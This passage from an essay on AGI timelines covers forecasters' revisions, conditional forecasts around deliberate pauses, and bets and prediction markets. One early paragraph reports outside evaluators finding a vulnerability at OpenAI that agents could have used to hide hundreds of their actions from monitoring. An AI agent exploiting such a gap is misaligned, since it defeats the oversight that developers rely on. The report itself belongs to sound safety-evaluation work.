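- the scaling curves and access to internal models that any test for a plateau needs

The schedule would settle Archimedes' question. The delay was real if Anthropic had planned since the summer to begin pretraining in November and had the chips ready, but not if it had always planned to begin in January. The 14-day wait should be even easier to verify, because evaluators would only have to compare the date training finished with the date capability researchers first used the new model. They could find it harder to judge whether Anthropic had met its "higher standard" of alignment, since that depends on what the company counts as good enough.

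Amodei says Anthropic's embedded evaluators have begun work. A White House accord on superintelligence has recommended similar steps for the whole industry, and Amodei now wants legislation to require them. OpenAI has let two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, carry out a pilot review of its internal systems.

The results so far show that outsiders can find problems the company has missed. In October, according to Reuters, METR and Redwood reported several new vulnerabilities at OpenAI, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Evaluators who stay inside the company can check whether the weaknesses they find have been fixed, which a one-time review may not do.

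METR's November assessment of Anthropic instead addressed how fast the company's research was advancing, which is close to what a forecaster needs to tell a pause from a plateau. But Anthropic's redactions still left outsiders relying partly on trust. A company can also ask evaluators it invited in voluntarily to leave, unlike bank supervisors, who answer to a regulator with legal powers.

Evaluators could reduce the problem by publishing whether a large run was scheduled before the pause, whether it stopped on the date the company gave, and whether small experiments still followed the old scaling curve. These facts would not reveal how a model works or help a competitor much. For Anthropic's delay, the company's records already contain the first two facts, and its evaluators could publish them before the postponed run begins.

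## How forecasters have revised and defended their dates

Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast of AGI within twenty years is the best-known failed prediction, but there are many others. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that more than a third placed its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts, and predictions whose dates had not yet passed resembled the ones that had already failed.

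We learn little from a date that its author never revisits. Several of today's forecasters publish revised dates and explain the changes, sometimes every few months, so we can see how they reacted to disappointing AI progress in 2025 and surprising progress in 2026.

### The dates in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a future in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. That was the team's mode, the single most likely year for AGI. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI was 50% likely to have arrived, were later, though many readers assumed that the team expected AGI in 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the co-authors, suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case and admitted that the team had kept 2027 partly because changing it would be annoying.

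The mode and median of a forecast can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 18% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later decades. The most likely year (the mode) is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029.

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median AGI forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-author Eli Lifland. AGI here means AI at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task, which the group calls top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI.

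| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | Lifland no longer remembers exactly |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Kokotajlo: an argument about the gap between benchmarks and real work; Lifland: the scenario's own forecasting model |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Kokotajlo: a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt; Lifland: errors in the model, and evidence that AI had slowed some programmers down |
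| November 2025 | About 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: progress slower than the scenario; Lifland: early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The new model, with adjustments |

Kokotajlo's dates had moved much further in the other direction before the table begins, from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's date also moved earlier, from 2050 in July 2022 to 2038 in January 2024 and 2035 that summer. He writes that he has forgotten the reasons for both moves. He deserves credit for admitting this, but nobody can now check whether the fifteen-year revision was sound.

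The 2025 revisions are better documented. Some of the pressure came from an outside critic, writing as titotal, who challenged the forecasting model behind the AI 2027 scenario in detail. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts that some of those points were useful in building its replacement. The new model, introduced in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did. The group attributed the difference more to changes in the modelling than to new evidence about AI, so the later dates are only partly a sign that AI progress had disappointed.

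Several newspapers made larger mistakes in January 2026. According to the group's clarification, the Guardian, the Independent and others compared the old mode with output from the new model. They also attributed that output to Kokotajlo, although the website showed results for Lifland's assumptions. Comparing a 2027 mode with a median at the end of 2030 suggests a delay of nearly four years, but Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half. Articles that still give 2030 as his date quote a forecast the group has since replaced three times.

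### Earlier dates in 2026

The first sign that the later dates might not last came when the group graded its own predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's numbers with events and found progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario's takeoff ran through 2027, from about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029.

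The group's result was 58% to 66% when it averaged over categories and 75% when it averaged over individual predictions. A critic at Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, and that by the group's own estimate, AI's boost to programmers' productivity was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. A member of the group replied that the leading companies' revenue had since exceeded the scenario's prediction. Both points are fair, but productivity matters more for a forecast in which AI speeds up its own development, because revenue can grow quickly without that happening.

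The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder exists when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their TED-AI medians also moved about a year and a half earlier. They attributed the changes to METR's revised task set, results from newer models, and a shorter estimated doubling time for the time horizon (4 to 4.5 months instead of 5.5). Kokotajlo, but not Lifland, also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

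That change was a judgment. Lowering the requirement from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), or just over six months at his doubling time, if the doubling time stays constant. More than a third of his revision may therefore have come from the lower requirement. He had good reason to reconsider, but a reader less impressed by Opus 4.6 can add the six months back to his forecast, because the post gave both numbers.

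In August the AI Futures Project changed its dates only slightly but added two new ways of reaching them. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the group prefers, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. It assumes that the extra speed, *U* − 1, doubles every *D* months until uplift reaches the level of an automated coder, *U\**:

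months needed = D × log₂((U\* − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20. These give a wait of 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, until May 2028. But the current uplift is very uncertain. A METR study had found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while an Anthropic staff survey gave an average of 4. With an uplift of 1.2 and nothing else changed, the wait is 33 months, a year longer.

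Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. The agreement deserves less weight than he gave it, since the same people chose the inputs for all three. The group said its members might have been "subconsciously biased" towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs. Lifland pushed his dates later to allow for unknown errors. He had done the same in 2025, when his median for a superhuman coder was 2030 and the model's was December 2028, and he now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth.

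The August post also clarified what the forecasts assume about deliberate slowdowns. Until then, some members had assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down, while the group's published notes implied that the dates allowed for such slowdowns. From August, all its forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Medians from before and after August may therefore not be forecasts of quite the same thing.

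### The revision of 10 November

Less than three months later, the group moved its dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. A SAR exists roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone for its research than on the best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Kokotajlo's August figure for that was 23%, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog.

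The main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 covers in more detail than most. METR's central estimate was that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, which matches the group's estimate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast.

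This was far more than the group's own model had predicted. Even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. The group then used several methods to estimate when a SAR would arrive.

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's "research taste", its judgment about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
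| Extend the growth in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's chart of how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect that each point on the Epoch index has on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the existing model that show a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

These dates support each other less than they seem to, because most of them depend on evidence from Anthropic. If METR has overestimated the acceleration there, or the staff have exaggerated how much AI helps them, several of them would move later. The earliest date is the most doubtful. Under Kokotajlo's assumptions, fewer than 4% of simulated runs would show such a large speed-up. The February date comes from unusual runs like these, in a model that Lifland and colleagues had just concluded was wrong somewhere. When they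 also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May, the date moved later.

A 4% prior means odds of 24 to 1 against. To reach even odds, someone who trusted the model completely would need METR's report to be 24 times as likely with a real speed-up as without one. The group never trusted the model that much, and METR spent 11 weeks on its investigation, so a large revision was reasonable. But a measurement this surprising is a reason to doubt both the model and the measurement. Lifland and colleagues wrote the post quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warned that it might contain errors.

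The new dates apply only if developers don't slow down a great deal. If they do and no SAR appears in 2027, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong. Smaller slowdowns don't void the forecast. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining sets progress back by only two or three days, so it could hardly explain a miss of a year. The group also wants an industry-wide pause, so the condition becomes less likely to hold as its forecast persuades more people.

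### Greenblatt, Sentinel and others who moved

In August 2025, by contrast, Greenblatt moved his dates later. Before that year's models appeared, he had seen reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress. He wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that such progress might have meant a time horizon of about eight hours by then, and he revised his dates because GPT-5 fell far short of that.

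Time horizons then grew faster than he expected, and by the spring of 2026 he had changed his mind. In comments under *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), he first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then rechecked his numbers and found he was close to Lifland on both milestones. He added that his views "aren't that stable on reflection", which is probably true of many other forecasters.

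The November evidence changed other people's views too. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) describes a shift among experts, including the forecasting group Sentinel, which moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Superhuman AI and a SAR are different milestones, so Sentinel's 2028 date doesn't necessarily conflict with the AI Futures Project's 2027 date. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks METR's report points to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected, although she had not seen the redacted evidence.

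Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these revisions but not entirely with their size. He puts the probability of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also asks why people needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their own pace. The question is fair, because a forecaster who already half-believed the companies should have revised partly before November and made a smaller change then. One defence is that METR had less motive to exaggerate than the companies did.

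### A sceptic who revised, and two who did not

Dwarkesh Patel had spent a year and a half arguing that models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their usefulness at work. Early in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects it by 2030 and thinks it could come as early as 2027.

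Patel did not conclude that the missing abilities had arrived. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. But he changed his view of whether that matters for AI research. Mathematics is worth doing mainly for the understanding it brings, so a machine that only settles conjectures leaves out much of the value. AI companies mostly want training recipes that work, whether or not anybody understands them, so the same narrow ability is worth far more to them. He expects AI researchers to supply whatever is still missing. His critics can therefore accept his old list of limits and dispute only that expectation.

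In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, keeps his median for full automation at 2040. He gives a 10% to 20% chance that a self-improvement loop will run a long way without extra chips over the next three years, while Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not. Erdil also expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Anyone can check these predictions, and if AI fails at them, even his slower forecast will look too fast.

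Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer, but two weeks later, after more thought and new evidence, he was much less comfortable with that position. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks people are revising their dates too quickly. He argues that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, and that people with later dates doubt the step from there to mastery of every other field. He also suspects that Anthropic has given its researchers more chips for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a large part of the explanation for the faster progress, but it did not rule out growth in compute for experiments. According to a model of Greenblatt's that Tadepalli uses, doubling the usual growth of experiment compute would by itself make progress about 1.24 times as fast.

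His strongest argument is about how much AI speeds up each researcher. Cotra reasons that doubling overall progress needs a much larger speed-up in researchers' work, because progress depends on chips to test their ideas as well as on the ideas themselves. She puts the speed-up needed at roughly tenfold, close to the 12-fold that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. Tadepalli's figures fit a rule in which making each researcher *s* times as fast is worth having *s*² times as many researchers, since extra people get in each other's way. By that rule, even a sevenfold speed-up would be worth having 49 times as many researchers, which implies that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI.

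By the same rule, the 40% of headcount that OpenAI's researchers would give up implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 (1 / √0.6). The comparison isn't quite fair, because they were choosing between frontier AI and an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than no AI. But for the total speed-up to reach seven, GPT-5.2 alone would have to make them more than five times as fast. Either Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI or Anthropic's staff's estimates are much too high.

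Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, takes a position between these. He expects models to become superhuman at engineering large chip clusters within a few years, which will make experiments much easier to run, but he doesn't expect the resulting models to be very different in kind.

### Surveys and crowds

Surveys of researchers have moved in the same direction as the individual forecasters, though their dates are still much later. Sarma and colleagues note that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, and the median for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Changing a question's format can shift answers by a similar amount, but that doesn't explain a change between surveys that use the same questions. The people who run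 these surveys have tried to keep them comparable. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes how the 2022 survey repeated the 2016 wording and got a similar response rate, 17% against 21% in 2016.

The answers aren't always consistent. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the 2023 respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 25% chance of arriving by the early 2030s, but gave AI only a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033. Machines that can do every task better than people can also do an AI researcher's tasks, so the second probability should be at least about as high as the first. The medians are therefore better evidence of how opinion has changed than of the year such machines will arrive.

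One forecast in a newer survey has already proved far too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, whose median date for AI solving an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026. But forecasts for future dates can so far be proved wrong only by events that come early, so a fair assessment also needs forecasts whose dates have passed.

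Metaculus has long run two AGI questions, known as "weak" and "strong". The weak one requires a single system that can pass a version of the Turing test, do well on a reasoning test and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old Atari game. The strong one adds a harder Turing test, higher scores on tests of knowledge and programming, and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts on these questions have fallen from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025, even where the criteria include robotics.

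Exact criteria let strangers agree on whether an event has happened, but they fix a definition that may become outdated. A system could do most of the world's office work and still fail the strong question because it can't build the car. The strong question also requires that somebody has publicly announced the system, so a model that a company kept to itself would not count. Forecasters who expect AI to improve on schedule but companies to withhold it should give a later date for that question than for the capability itself.

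### Why no method has a track record

Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Checking this requires many forecasts that have come due. Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI forecasting has no such record and nobody has independently validated the most influential models. Surveys, prediction markets and projections from computing power have all shifted to earlier dates. They think this agreement strengthens the evidence, but the methods share important weaknesses. They also find that people with similar training, organisations and data often reach very different conclusions.

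Forecasts of intermediate steps can be checked once their dates pass. Benjamin Todd has scored his own, along with those of a panel that includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
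| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd expected faster progress than most of the panel on both benchmarks but still greatly underestimated it. He concludes that superforecasters and the public did worst, and that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Someone who stretched the leaders' "six months" to between six and 18 months would have done well. Todd explains his own errors by saying that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between it and the old trend.

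This is the best record available, but forecasters can't use it to calibrate a date for AGI. Most of these forecasts underestimated the same fast trend, so they count as fewer separate misses than they appear to. They also focus disproportionately on mathematics and programming, where AI has improved most. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, and they were right. So the scores justify earlier dates in forecasts of test results, but a forecast of general ability depends on how far those results carry over to other work.

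### When a moving date counts against a forecaster

Forecast dates can slip even when the forecasting is honest, though critics often treat a later date as an admission of failure. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, whatever happened the year before. The median arrival date is then always about 6.6 years away (ln 0.5 / ln 0.9). Each year without AGI moves that date a year later, although the forecaster has learned nothing and made no mistake. This also makes it hard to hold forecasters accountable when they give only a median.

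Poor revisions are easier to spot in a forecaster's probability of AGI by a fixed date. A forecaster who expects to raise that probability next month should raise it now, so over the years the revisions should go up about as often as down. A long run in one direction suggests that the forecaster keeps reacting too little to new evidence. Kokotajlo's medians moved earlier for years, then later through 2025, then earlier again, so he at least changes direction when the evidence does. The forecasts in the researchers' surveys still lag behind events in mathematics, and they look worse by this standard.

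Some forecast dates can be pushed back without anyone being able to say they were wrong. In Dario Amodei's essays, the earliest date for powerful AI moved from 2026 to 2027 between October 2024 and January 2026, but he presented both as possibilities. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research gives Anthropic some credit for making predictions at all, but wishes it had been more precise and had also predicted what would happen along the way. The AI Futures Project does much better on both counts, but its main milestone keeps changing, from a superhuman coder in April 2025 to an automated coder that winter and a SAR in November 2026. Each change had reasons, but a reader who wants to follow one forecast throughout has to use the one for TED-AI.

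Sceptics get forecasts wrong too. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict AI's breakthrough in mathematics, and Todd quotes Gary Marcus calling that forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus could still be right about AI's other limits, but a critic that confident should record the miss and say what it changes before naming the next thing AI cannot do. Todd did this with his own estimate, which gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a mathematical problem by the end of 2027.

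## Writing a forecast that can be judged after a pause

Lifland and colleagues made their November forecast "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, people could argue for years about whether that condition was met. OpenAI's halts and Anthropic's six-week delay were deliberate, but whether any of them was substantial is a matter of opinion, and each side would by then know which answer supported its view. Forecasters can avoid most of this dispute by defining what counts as a substantial slowdown before anyone knows the result.

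### The ability, the date and the slowdown

The forecaster first chooses an ability and a test for it. If AGI means AI that does most cognitive work at or above human level, the test could draw 200 tasks from jobs people do at a computer, weighted by the hours people spend on them. Graders who don't know who did the work would compare the AI's results with an experienced professional's. The AI would pass if it did at least as well on more than half the tasks, for no more than the professional's fee. An unreleased model would count if outside evaluators had run the test on it. The deadline could be 31 December 2028.

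The definition of a slowdown needs as much detail.

| What to settle | Example |
|---|---|
| Which developers | At least two of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
| Which stage | Pretraining or reinforcement learning at the largest scale the company has used |
| How long | At least 90 days in total at each company before the deadline |
| Why | Safety, a law or an agreement, but not a shortage of chips or money |
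| Who confirms it | Evaluators inside each company who have seen the logs of its computing jobs |

The 90-day threshold is a judgment call. At the latest doubling time of about 110 days, a complete 90-day stop delays progress by roughly 0.8 of a doubling, and a much shorter stop could hardly explain missing a forecast by a year. The events of 2026 would not have counted as a pause under this definition, because OpenAI's two halts lasted at most 25 days and Anthropic has so far announced a delay of about 42 days.

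The definition would miss pacing, because a company can slow down without stopping a training run. A second clause could count any binding rule that makes all frontier developers wait at least 60 days before using a new model in research. The forecaster should also decide how to treat a slowdown that nobody can confirm. Assuming it did not happen seems fairest, since whoever wants to use it as an excuse then has to find the evidence.

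### One probability with a slowdown and one without

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by the end of 2028 a 50% chance without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. The overall forecast is

0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20% = 41%

A sceptic gives 5% without a slowdown and 3% with one, or about 4% overall. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts because officials can learn little from a single probability about whether anything they do would change it. The forecaster thinks a slowdown would lower the chance of AGI by 30 percentage points and the sceptic thinks it would lower it by two, so they disagree about the effect of a slowdown as well as the date.

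Suppose an observer starts with equal credence in the forecaster and the sceptic, who both assign the same probability to a slowdown. If there is no slowdown, the forecaster gives a 50% chance of no AGI by the end of 2028, and the sceptic gives 95%. If 2028 then ends without AGI, the observer's credence in the forecaster falls to 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.95), or about 34%. If there is a slowdown, the two give no AGI chances of 80% and 97%, so the same outcome lowers the observer's credence only to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.97), or about 45%.

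| Result at the end of 2028 | Credence in the forecaster |
|---|---|
| AGI, no slowdown | 91% |
| AGI despite a slowdown | 87% |
| No AGI, no slowdown | 34% |
| No AGI, and nobody can agree whether there was a slowdown | 38% |
| No AGI after a slowdown | 45% |
| No AGI after a slowdown, if the forecaster gave no probability for that case | 50% |

A pause therefore keeps a failed forecast from being refuted. After a miss, the forecaster gains 11 points of credence by persuading people that developers slowed down, and the sceptic gains as much by persuading them that no slowdown happened, so the two have to settle the definition of a slowdown beforehand. The last row shows why the second probability also matters, because a forecaster who gives only the first loses nothing if developers slow down.

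Even a clear miss is weaker evidence against a forecaster than people tend to assume. Credence in the forecaster would fall below 5% after five independent misses like the one without a slowdown, but only after sixteen like the one with a slowdown. Nobody can wait for sixteen deadlines, so the forecast also needs to predict results that can be checked earlier.

### Milestones that would change the forecast

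Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers for rethinking a long timeline, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or substantially automating more than half of AI research. A good trigger would probably turn out differently depending on who is right. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested a way of finding questions with this property. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who produced 75 questions, and had people estimate how informative each answer would be about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

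A simple version of this works for AGI. OpenAI's agents finished 35% of four- to eight-hour research tasks without help in October 2026. Suppose the milestone is finishing 80% of such tasks by the end of 2027. The forecaster thinks the agents have an 80% chance of reaching it if AGI is coming by the end of 2028, and a 20% chance otherwise. If the forecaster starts at 50% for AGI by the end of 2028, the forecast rises to 80% when the agents reach the milestone and falls to 20% when they don't.

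A time horizon of two work weeks on METR's tests by the same date would be a less informative milestone. On the present trend, models will reach it around the end of 2026, so the chance of success might be 0.98 if general AI is imminent and 0.9 if it isn't. Success would raise the forecast from 50% to only 52%. Failure would cut it to 17% but is unlikely, so on average the forecast would move by about four points, compared with 30 for the first milestone. The forecaster should choose the first milestone and write down now that the forecast will fall from 50% to 20% if the agents miss it and evaluators have confirmed that there was no slowdown.

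Scoring milestones by pace, as Lifland and Kokotajlo do for *AI 2027*, lets readers grade the months before a pause separately. If events moved at 75% of the predicted pace for a year and a half, then at 30% during a confirmed slowdown, the forecast was somewhat too fast even before the pause, and the pause explains only the drop from 75% to 30%.

Grading one's own forecast has risks, though. In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%. They had removed some older predictions from the evaluation, and they wondered whether they should have used a different measure for their biggest error, public attention to AI. They disclosed both points, and the changes may well be sensible. It would still be better to fix the list of milestones at the start and have someone else do the grading.

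### Pauses are more likely when progress is fast

The forecaster's 50% could mean the chance of AGI in an imagined world where nobody slows down no matter what happens, which is how the AI Futures Project has forecast since August. It could also mean the chance of AGI in the cases where no slowdown actually takes place, which is the only version anyone can score.

The two would be equal if slowdowns happened at random, but slowdowns probably don't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributed the momentum for a pause to that summer's "extraordinary yet unsettling leaps in capabilities". An older pair of Metaculus questions shows the same pattern, though with very small probabilities. Forecasters gave a 3% chance that a developer would pause training over a dangerous capability if a model passed a test of autonomous replication, and a 1%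 chance if none did.

The size of the difference is easy to underestimate. Suppose AI is equally likely to be on a fast path or a slow one.

| | Fast path | Slow path |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of a slowdown | 50% | 10% |

If nobody ever slowed down, the chance of AGI would be 50%. But in 100 such situations, 70 have no slowdown, and 45 of those 70 are on the slow path. AGI arrives in 27 of the 70, or 39%. A forecaster who said 50% for a world where nobody ever slows down would be right, but would look overconfident to anyone checking the cases without a slowdown. A forecast that will be scored on those cases should be 39%.

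A slowdown can also be evidence in itself. If the sceptic in the earlier example had thought a slowdown only 10% likely, while the forecaster said 30%, then a slowdown followed by no AGI would raise credence in the forecaster to about 71%. That increase is reasonable if developers stopped because their models were becoming dangerous, but a bad mistake if they had hit a plateau and called it a pause. The definition of a slowdown should therefore require someone to confirm why developers stopped, as well as that they did.

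### How existing questions and bets handle a pause

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage in December 2024, sets out unusually detailed terms for a bet. Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing a bug-free program of more than 10,000 lines from a plain-language description and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to one Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage needed to be about 91% confident of winning to expect to break even.

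They wanted the bet to test what is technically feasible at modest cost, which they put at about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks per task. A model that a company keeps to itself could therefore count if the judges learn of it. But the terms don't cover a pause. If developers stopped training in 2027 and the existing models fell short, nobody could build a better one for $1 million, and Brundage would lose. He thinks AI needs "brakes", so he could lose because of a policy he supports.

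Marcus has also tried to bet against Elon Musk. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered to bet against AGI by 2029, defined as passing at least three of five tests. Two years later, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered another bet, and an investor raised the stake to $10 million, as Marcus described in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. The short deadline is an advantage because it passed before any of the 2026 pauses, so no one can use them to excuse Musk's forecast.

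Metaculus ran a conditional pair of forecasts on AGI. The 15 forecasters expected AGI in May 2030 if three AI companies constrained capabilities before 2026, and in April 2028 if they didn't. The condition came from the question *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement*, which required at least three frontier developers to sign a joint commitment. None did, so Metaculus annulled the 2030 forecast, which means no one can score it. The 2028 forecast still stands, but its condition covered only the period through the end of 2025. If a pause in 2027 delayed AGI by a year, Metaculus would still score that forecast as if there had been no pause. To prevent this, a forecast's condition should apply until the forecast resolves.

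A separate question, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, required a company to pause every run above a certain size for safety reasons, but its rules stated that "the length of the pause does not matter". An 11-day halt would therefore count as much as a year-long one. OpenAI's September halt might have qualified, but its August slowdown probably wouldn't have, because other training continued. At one point Metaculus forecasters gave such an announcement a 2.5% chance before 2026. None came by then, but OpenAI's first halt came about half a year after that deadline.

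By 10 October 2026, traders on the prediction market Polymarket gave a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause training that month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had postponed a run due to start that month. A trader would need to know whether postponing a run counts as pausing one, and whether the date of the decision or the date of the announcement counts.

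Other markets are settled by what a company says about AGI, regardless of what its systems can do. CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024), a record kept by the American derivatives regulator, lists a contract on whether OpenAI will *claim* to have achieved AGI. A similar market covers any company. Its rules, given in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, require an explicit statement that the company has achieved AGI and exclude phrases like "near-AGI", so OpenAI's remark that Astra likely marks the onset of AGI would probably not be enough. A company could pause all training and still make the announcement, or build AGI and say nothing. The prices are therefore forecasts of corporate statements, and people shouldn't quote them as odds that AGI will exist.

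### Counting computing power instead of years

A forecaster can also predict how much more work AGI needs and leave the date open. Suppose the forecast is that AGI will arrive by the time effective computing power, which also counts better algorithms, has grown 100-fold. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it grows tenfold a year, so this would take two years. If a slowdown cut growth to about 3.2-fold a year, it would take four years, but the forecast wouldn't change. The forecast fails if effective computing power grows 100-fold and AGI hasn't arrived, even if there was a pause along the way.

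The AI Futures Project's model already works partly like this. It estimates the effective computing power that an automated coder would need, then converts that into a date. It also ties AI companies' revenue to capability rather than to the date, so that it can allow for slower growth in data centres.

Nobody can observe effective computing power directly. Measuring how much algorithms have improved requires deciding when two models are equally capable, which requires some test of capability. The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledges this and calls the idea that a single figure for training compute determines capability "increasingly fraught". The group's website now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index by default. A forecast in effective computing power is therefore partly a forecast of benchmark scores, and it shares their bias towards tasks that a machine can check.

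A single total also doesn't show what the chips are used for. Ten times as much pretraining might improve capability only a little, while ten times as much reinforcement learning improves it a lot. Sarma and colleagues rate computing trends among the more robust signals, though they note that computing power is necessary but not sufficient for capability.

Research effort is no easier to measure now that agents do much of the research. By Naam's figures, OpenAI's token use has grown far faster than its number of experiments, so a forecast set to come due after a certain number of tokens could be due long before one set in experiments.

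Forecasts like these may also never be tested. If developers stop for a decade, a forecaster who named only an amount of computing power can't be proved wrong during that decade. It is sensible to use such forecasts as a supplement, by publishing the two dated probabilities along with the amount of computing power at which the forecaster would abandon the prediction.

### Forecasts that help to cause a pause

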